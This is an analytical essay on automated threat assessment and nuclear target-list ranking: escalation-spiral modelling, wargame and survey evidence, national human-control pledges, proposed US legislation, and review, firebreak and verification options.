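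These assessments rely mostly on engineering judgement, and neither side of the debate can cite a public test against a real missile force. The case that enough weapons would survive looks stronger for submarines and large arsenals than for a small force caught in its garrisons. Horowitz's argument partly depends on the defender hiding its launchers, which it might not be doing before a surprise attack. A nervous government therefore has a reason to disperse its launchers early in a crisis, when the movement is most likely to alarm the other side.

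### How two automated assessments could feed each other

Suppose that countries A and B each use software to set an alert level between 0 and 100. Both start at zero, and each program raises its own level by a fixed fraction of the other side's last rise:

next rise = fraction × the other side's last rise

A false positive then raises A's level by 10 points. All the numbers in this model are invented.

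| Fraction on both sides | First five rises, starting with A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 | A settles at about 28 and B at about 22 |
| 0.95 | 10, 9.5, 9.0, 8.6, 8.1 | A slowly reaches 100 and B ends close to it |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | Both reach 100 |

With a fraction of 0.8, the rises shrink and the crisis levels off, though both countries are now on alert because of an event that never happened. With 0.95, the rises also shrink, but they still add up to a full alert. With 1.1, each rise is larger than the last.

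If the two sides use different fractions, the result depends on their product. When B uses 1.1 and A uses 0.8, the product is 0.88, so the rises eventually die out. One cautious country can therefore stop the spiral, but here only after A has reached about 83 and B about 92.

Human delay gives people time to find the error. If each automatic response takes one minute and both sides use a fraction of 1.1, A reaches 100 after ten minutes. If an officer takes an hour to approve each response, A takes ten hours to reach 100, which is long enough to recheck the sensors or telephone the other capital. But officers who approve every rise only delay the same result. If they reduce each proposed rise by 30% on average, the fraction falls from 1.1 to 0.77, and the two sides' levels settle at about 25 and 19.

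A military that limits only the size of each automatic change would still have a program that could reach the top level in small steps. If neither program can add more than 5 points in one response, A still reaches 100, but after 36 minutes instead of ten. If each program can instead add no more than 15 points in total without a person's approval, both levels stop at 15.

Schwartz and Horowitz mention a real disaster, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. Trading programs can all receive the same prices almost at once, but militaries have to observe each other despite clouds, deception and gaps between satellite passes. An alert spiral would therefore probably run more slowly and less regularly than in the model.

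The model also leaves out reasons for an alert to fall. Once a country has dispersed its launchers, it may feel safer and respond less to the next rise. Leaders can send reassurances, and each side may miss some of what the other does. But the fraction could also grow during a crisis, as each government became more willing to believe the worst. Nobody has measured the fraction for any pair of countries, so the model cannot estimate how likely a spiral is.

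### When a conventional update looks nuclear

Analysts call the overlap between conventional and nuclear forces entanglement. SIPRI cites American early-warning satellites, which look for both conventional and nuclear attacks, and nuclear-capable stealth bombers that also train to sink ships with conventional weapons. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An opponent watching these forces often can't tell which kind of mission is under way.

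U.S. Strategic Command is bringing conventional and nuclear planning closer together under the name "conventional-nuclear integration". Its planners want conventional and nuclear forces to support each other, and conventional forces to be able to keep fighting after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon. This could give a president more alternatives to a nuclear strike, but it could also make it harder for a rival to recognise a routine update to a conventional target list.

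In one hypothetical case, new intelligence during a conventional war moves an air-defence radar from 30th to fourth place on a target list. The radar happens to be near a nuclear missile base. Software sends a drone to look at the radar, and commanders move a bomber within range. The bomber carries conventional weapons but could carry nuclear ones. The rival sees surveillance near its missiles and a nuclear-capable aircraft approaching. If the rival's software scores both as preparation for a nuclear strike, the feedback in the model could begin without an error on either side.

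Entanglement also makes each sign weaker evidence of nuclear intentions. If nuclear-capable bombers fly throughout a conventional war, a calm analyst should give one more flight little weight, but can no longer be sure that the flight is conventional. A government with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than one that expects to lose its missiles.

Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 explicitly includes drones among the air and space attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that a conventional strike on nuclear forces does not always lead straight to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed its drones with a disarming strike,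 as Russia might fear the United States would.

### What people did in crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the closest thing to an experiment on human reactions. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran two games with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power defending an ally against another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups, giving one an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and telling the other that those capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same, including Purple's scripted moves, which became steadily more aggressive.

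CSIS concludes that varying levels of AI capability had "no observable effect on strategy". Both groups mixed diplomacy, economic pressure, information campaigns and military steps, and their estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly. But the games varied what players knew about Purple's AI, and neither group's rival had clearly better AI than the other's. No player had to decide how to respond to software that could find Green's missiles. The result is therefore little evidence about the main fear, and CSIS recommends further games with different levels of capability.

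The groups did differ in the last round, after Purple had struck warning radars, satellites and airfields with conventional weapons. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a stronger response but kept it conventional. This was the only statistically significant difference among six comparisons that CSIS reports. If the comparisons were independent and AI made no difference, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one such result at the usual 5% threshold. With so few players, the games could also have missed all but very large effects.

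In their discussions, both groups of players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, which a changing target list might also prompt. They worried that Purple's automated warning system would misread the deployment, but decided that the information was worth the risk. Some expected the danger to be small, because the past events used to train the software would include many surveillance flights and very few wars. That argument is reasonable for ordinary days but less reassuring in a crisis, when designers might have set the software to react to weaker signs.

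In a RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. The study was exploratory and concerned conventional war, so it shows one way escalation can happen but not how often.

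The two games do not necessarily conflict, because the CSIS games never had two fast systems reacting to each other. People made all of Green's decisions, and Purple followed a script. The RAND result suggests that automating the response may matter more than automating the analysis. If so, automatically moving sensors and forces would be a greater concern than automatically reordering the target list.

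The Atlantic Council study asked experts how NATO should respond to a lethal attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. The experts preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it least likely that NATO would explode a nuclear weapon to disable the drones' electronics, and agreed that doing so over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Kunertova concludes that the response depends on what the attack hits, how much damage it does and whether people die, and that the use of AI does not lower the nuclear threshold. The experts regarded enemy troops nearby as more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones.

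Kunertova still expects the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI to raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. The workshop also dealt with NATO's reaction to a drone attack, so it cannot show how Russia would react if it believed NATO could track its missile launchers. The study's recommendation that NATO deter adversaries partly by keeping its sensitive AI systems mysterious may add to the danger, since the CSIS players who knew least about their rival's AI hit back hardest. Secrecy about how a targeting system works may protect it from tampering, but it also leaves a rival to guess what the system can do.

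### Could a rival make its threats more believable by automating them?

A country that fears a disarming strike might automate part of its retaliation. The Soviet Union did this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government could also use automation aggressively, to make its nuclear threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war against another nuclear power may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer. The usual comparison is with a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve.

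Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the argument in *Out of the Loop* with three surveys in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces, and had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In the other, the launch was not automated. Members of the public read one version, while 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

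In the first survey, of 800 people, automation raised the average estimate of the chance of a Russian launch by about 12 percentage points. With automation, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% without it. That survey stressed that a computer would make the final decision. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left this out. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer made them significantly more willing to back down.

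The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of a launch at about 39% in both versions, but their support for defying Russia was nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

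These results suggest that an automated threat might make some people readier to back down. In the 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise them more strongly, writing that automation made Russia's threats both more credible and more effective, though they later acknowledge that the effects were modest and somewhat inconsistent. Only the first survey, which used the strongest wording, found both effects in the same group.

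A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the system existed. Survey respondents were told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would be unlikely to reveal its code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A government could also gain some of the same advantage by falsely claiming to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a moderate chance that the claim was true might worry an opponent.

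An automated threat would also expose both countries to errors in the threat assessment. If the software had a 0.1% chance each day of mistaking something else for a NATO attack, the chance of an accidental launch over a 30-day crisis would be about 3%. In the first survey, the public put the risk of a mistaken launch 13 points higher with automation than without it, but the MPs saw no significant difference.

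## Do existing rules and safeguards cover target lists?

Existing rules mostly do not cover target lists. Nuclear-armed states have promised to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and US law protects the human steps that carry out a president's order. The United States, Britain and France have also promised human control over actions that inform the decision. That could include ranking targets, but none of the three has said whether it does. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would ban the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets, though its wording might still allow software to rank them.

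In a hypothetical case, software raises its threat assessment for a missile base, which moves the base from 14th to third on the target list. A planner then adds the base to a strike option, the president chooses that option, and crews launch missiles at the base. A rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons applies only to the president's choice, and a rule about carrying out the decision applies only to the launch, so neither covers the change that put the base into the option.

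### What seven governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects official statements from every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea. The table gives their main wording. The Russian text is an unofficial machine translation.

| Government | Words of the commitment | Could it cover target lists? |
|---|---|---|
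| United States, Britain and France (2022) | human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Yes, if ranking targets is "critical to informing" a decision |
| United States (2026) | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, if ranking targets counts as "informing" |
| Britain (2022) | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Probably not |
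| China, with the United States (2024) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China (2025) | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Probably not, since a target list is not a weapons system |
| Russia (2026) | human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| India (2026) | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes, if choosing a target is such a decision |
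| Pakistan (undated) | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not by itself |

Pakistan has also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The Blueprint repeats the phrase "informing and executing", so Pakistan's stated position is close to that of the three Western powers.

The base's new rank informs the president's decision in the ordinary sense of the word, because it determined what the option contained. But a government could reply that no single ranking is "critical", since officers review the option later. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not fully explained which actions the phrase covers.

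The same report offers some support for a broad reading. American documents describe how commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets, and require the secretary of defence to approve the plans. India's cabinet committee on security has reviewed the targeting strategy for a retaliatory attack. If governments regard these steps as part of deciding on nuclear use, their promises of human control should cover those steps too.

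Requiring a "human in the loop" would not necessarily cover target lists either. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a person is in the loop if a weapons system needs someone to select and authorise specific targets. A person is only "on the loop" if they can stop an action but do not have to approve it. In the design that Saltini and colleagues describe, the new ranking takes effect at once and officers can reverse it later. Officers would therefore be in the loop for the strike but only on the loop for the list, so a government could accept this design and still keep its promise about launches.

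The US-China statement of November 2024 is the narrowest of the commitments. Either country could automate the threat assessment, the target list and the choice of options and still comply, as long as a person made the final decision. The statement still matters politically because two rivals agreed on it. Presidents Biden and Xi also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully.

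A more precise agreement would face objections. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "traceability" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. A rule about target lists would probably need such terms. The commander of Russia's missile forces has also called replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility that Russia could do so later.

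Some countries without nuclear weapons object to a promise of human control for a different reason. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these countries worry that the promise could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of this objection, the United States left the promise out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking other countries' support.

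The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The Arms Control Association wrote in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were holding no talks on how to implement or enforce human control.

### Strategic Command's change of wording

In 2025, Strategic Command promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. In 2026, it worded the promise differently, saying that AI would not replace human decision-making critical to "advising and executing" them.

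"Advising" is narrower than "informing". A sensor report or a ranked list can inform a president, but advice is usually a person's recommendation. The rest of the sentence also changed, from requiring human involvement in actions, whether a person or a program performs them, to a commitment only that AI will not replace human decisions. In the hypothetical case, the 2025 wording arguably requires a person to take part when the base moves to third place, while the command could satisfy the 2026 wording by having a planner approve the finished option.

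The change probably has no legal effect. Neither version is a law or defines "critical", and whoever drafted the 2026 statement may have used "advising" without intending to narrow the promise. The US government's report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still uses "informing and executing", so the change is only weak evidence that national policy has loosened. But it does show that "informing" is unreliable protection for target lists, because the command that keeps the list could drop the word without announcing a policy change.

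The command also now describes AI as more important to its work. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the command's leader as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission. A year earlier, General Cotton had described adoption as still ahead. In the 2026 statement, the commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data and did not mention target lists. Kimball warns that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of "not only key decisions, but the plans that support them".

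### What American law and the proposed bills cover

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects the steps between the president's order and the launch, but does not cover how the president's options came about. The section is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular use of AI.

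Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would turn part of this policy into a prohibition by barring the Pentagon from using AI for the "execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Her office said in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) that the bill would ensure that only the president can decide to launch. But the text restricts only the launch, not the advice behind it, so a program could recommend a nuclear strike and choose its targets without breaking the rule.

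Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further. It would ban AI for the "selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" as well as for launching one. Her office called this an "absolute prohibition" in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

However, the bill does not define "selection", and other parts of it suggest that ranking targets may not count as selecting them. The bill would make it Pentagon policy that AI "may support analysis, prioritization, recommendations, automation, and other decision-support functions". Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons lists "prioritizing selected targets" as a task that software can perform after an operator has selected them. The Pentagon could argue that people selected every base on the target list years ago and that the software only puts them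 in order.

That argument is weak if a strike option covers the 20 highest-ranked targets, because moving a base from 21st to 20th in effect selects it. But a court or an inspector general would have to infer this, because the text doesn't say it. A clearer ban would cover any AI output that adds a target to a strike option or removes one, though it would still not cover the threat assessment that made the base look dangerous.

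The bill's approval rules might do more to safeguard target lists than its ban. They apply to "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include combining intelligence and recommending targets for lethal operations. An under secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve each use in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would have to test the software under realistic conditions, record its known failure modes, give operators a way to override it and keep logs for later investigation. It would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using a category of such software, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

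The bill would also require the responsible officers to have the information they need to understand significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". If nobody can reconstruct how a neural network reached an output, that exception could remove most of the requirement.

Neither bill has passed on its own. The Senate sent both to its Armed Services Committee, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she introduced it and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected the committee to include her proposals in its draft.

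The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft banned the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but left out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for targeting, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Most of the AI language came from a different bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

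Some other rules in the Senate draft could help with target lists. The draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a central record of failures and near misses. If these rules applied to planning software as well as weapons, investigators could find out why a base had moved from 14th to third place. The records might reveal a fault before it affected a real decision, though they would not prevent the change in ranking.

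The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Negotiators often change or drop provisions from committee drafts, so the June wording shows what senators proposed but may not match what Congress enacted.

The exact wording of the law matters more now because the Pentagon has changed how it buys AI. Liang reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Under such a contract, a supplier could not forbid the use of its model to rank nuclear targets unless the law already forbade it.

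### Reviews and tests inside one government

A government could make its target lists safer without any agreement with a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends periodic, independent reviews of how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. NTI argues that human control of the launch is not enough if leaders rely on AI to understand the situation. It lists targeting among the uses of AI that need attention, although its examples of AI already in use come from conventional wars.

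A review could find faults that no single office would notice. Reviewers might enter a false report about the base into a copy of the system and follow it through the threat assessment, the list and the strike option. This test would show whether one program supplied all three, and whether planners were using rankings before anyone had approved them.

The military drawbacks of a review would be modest, because it would not take away any capability. It would take experts' time, delay some software and give more people access to secret plans. The larger problem is that AI systems change quickly. In a hypothetical case where engineers updated the system every month and reviewers examined it every three years, only one version in 36 would have had a full review. Major updates would need their own reviews.

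The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes standard tests for AI before and during its use in nuclear systems. Some would measure how often a model produces made-up information. Others would measure whether operators rely on the system too much when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Specialists would also attack the system to look for weaknesses.

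These tests address some of the failures most likely to affect a target list, such as a language model turning an unconfirmed report into a confident summary. The proposal focuses on early warning and decision support, so it would need additional tests for target ranking. One test could run the software repeatedly on the same evidence and count how often the 20 highest-ranked targets change. Another could insert a false report and measure how many strike options change as a result. None of these tests could show how well the software recognises real preparations for an attack.

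Under the proposal, Strategic Command would help write the tests and carry them out. It knows best how the software would work in practice, but it also wants the software in service. NTI recommends an outside reviewer, who would have less reason to accept a poor result. The federation also wants the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal. AI specialists would then take part when officials weigh speed against safety, but they would not have a veto.

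A rival could not verify the results of either proposal. A government could announce that it had completed a review or publish its test methods, but it would keep the weaknesses it found secret so that nobody could exploit them. A review that removes a fault would still make false alarms and wrong rankings less likely, even if the rival doubted that the fault was gone.

### Rules between rivals

Su and colleagues doubt that countries would accept broad bans on military AI, because each would hope to gain an advantage from the technology. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, using as models two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Both set out how forces should behave when they meet, without limiting their equipment.

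A similar agreement could limit what happens after a target list changes. Suppose software sends a drone to look at the base because of its new rank. A rule that kept drones at least 50 kilometres (an arbitrary figure) from nuclear missile bases would prevent the flight from alarming the rival. The rival could check compliance with its own radar, so this proposal would be the easiest to verify.

The rule could make inadvertent escalation less likely, but it could also make the list less accurate. The military would have less information about the base, and old information is one of the main causes of wrong rankings. The rule would also do nothing about satellites.

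Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear systems, similar to one that technology companies promised in 2024 for dangerous models. On a target list, it could restore the last ranking an officer approved. This would limit the damage from corrupted data or a faulty update if somebody noticed the problem. The military would have to keep the older list usable and train enough staff to work without the software. A rival could not tell whether the mechanism existed or worked.

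The report suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as a quick first agreement. Governments might accept this more easily because nobody is thought to have deployed such a weapon. The ban would prevent a machine from carrying out a nuclear attack by itself, but it would not cover target lists.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls on the major nuclear powers to make a formal and preferably binding promise to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise would have the same gap as the existing ones. Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, and this proposal is more relevant to target lists.

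A firebreak could let software change the target list but require an officer's agreement before the change moved any drones, bombers or launchers. This would interrupt the cycle in which two automated systems react to each other. It would also delay sending sensors to a launcher, which might move before they arrived. Two governments could discuss the firebreak's design without revealing their lists, though neither could confirm that the other had installed it.

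### A ban on AI changes to target lists

The most direct proposal is to ban AI from "autonomously altering or recommending target lists in nuclear operations". States have adopted this ban in one of four imagined futures in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, the materials for an exercise in Washington in April 2025. The organisers wrote the futures for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society to discuss.

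The ban was therefore part of the scenario given to participants, not a conclusion they reached. The instructions asked them not to "fight the scenario". In the scenario, near-disasters caused by AI errors in Ukraine and Taiwan had frightened leaders into cooperating, and all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel had signed a declaration begun by the United States and China. The materials do not test whether governments would agree to a ban without such a scare, or whether a ban would work.

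The wording is also too ambiguous to use as a rule. If "autonomously" applies only to altering, AI may never recommend a target list. If it also applies to recommending, software might still be allowed to suggest a ranking when an officer asks for one.

If the AI system were banned from altering the list, each new ranking would be a proposal until an officer accepted it. Until then, the base would stay in 14th place, and nobody would build an option from the unapproved ranking. This would close the gap in the design that Saltini and colleagues describe, but hurried officers could still approve every proposal without checking it carefully.

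A ban on recommendations would go further but might achieve less than its supporters expect, because if software could still estimate the threat from each base, officers would probably use those estimates to rank the targets themselves. In the earlier example with targets A, B and C, an officer who multiplied the software's numbers on a calculator would get the same order, C, B, A, and the false report would still put the least urgent target at the top. To keep out all AI errors, a ban would have to cover threat assessment too, which would also rule out software that dismisses false alarms.

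Updating the list more slowly would matter little for a country targeting fixed silos and command posts, but more for one targeting mobile launchers. In the earlier invented example, a ban on automatic changes would require seven officers to check all 40 changes an hour. A ban on recommendations would require 14 officers if ranking a target from scratch took twice as long as checking a change.

The delay from ranking targets by hand could matter more than the staffing it requires. Blair's estimates imply that a president would have 18 minutes to decide on a long-range missile strike against a launcher whose location stays accurate for an hour. If ranking by hand added 20 minutes, there would be no time left to decide. A military planner would see this as a lost chance to destroy a launcher. But it would also spare the president a deadline, and it might reassure a rival that feared for its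 second-strike capability.

A narrower rule could avoid much of the downside. Software could rank targets and suggest changes, but a named officer would have to check the evidence for a change before it could affect a strike option or move forces. That would leave the long lower part of the list to the software. The rule would also cover the base in the hypothetical case, which none of the commitments or laws quoted above clearly covers.

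### Could a rival check?

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not which program ranks its targets. Inspections would not solve this problem, because engineers could reinstall a ranking program after the inspectors left, and no government is likely to show its target list to a country on it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

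The exercise materials mention zero-knowledge proofs as a possible technical answer. These cryptographic methods prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a government could prove that every change in a sealed record carried an officer's digital signature, without disclosing the targets. But the proof could not show that the military had no second list outside that record, or that the officer had looked at the evidence before signing.

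A rival might look for indirect signs. If drones always moved within seconds of a new report, software was probably sending them. A longer delay would prove little, because a cheating government could add one deliberately. In a war, so many forces would be moving that the pattern would be hard to see.

Another of the exercise's imagined futures shows why this worries governments. Some states restrict AI in their nuclear forces, others exploit that restraint, and the cautious states have to decide whether to lift their own restrictions. The risk of being exploited is a reasonable objection to an agreement meant mainly to reassure a rival, but a weaker objection to rules that protect a country from its own mistakes. For example, nuclear-armed states fitted their weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Such a lock protects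 its owner even if no other country installs one.

The same reasoning applies to a rule that officers must approve changes to strike options. A country with secure submarines could adopt the rule alone, because its ability to retaliate does not depend on finding a rival's launchers quickly. A country that planned to destroy those launchers before they could fire would give up more by adopting the rule, and would have a stronger reason to insist on verifying that its rivals complied, which nobody yet knows how to do.
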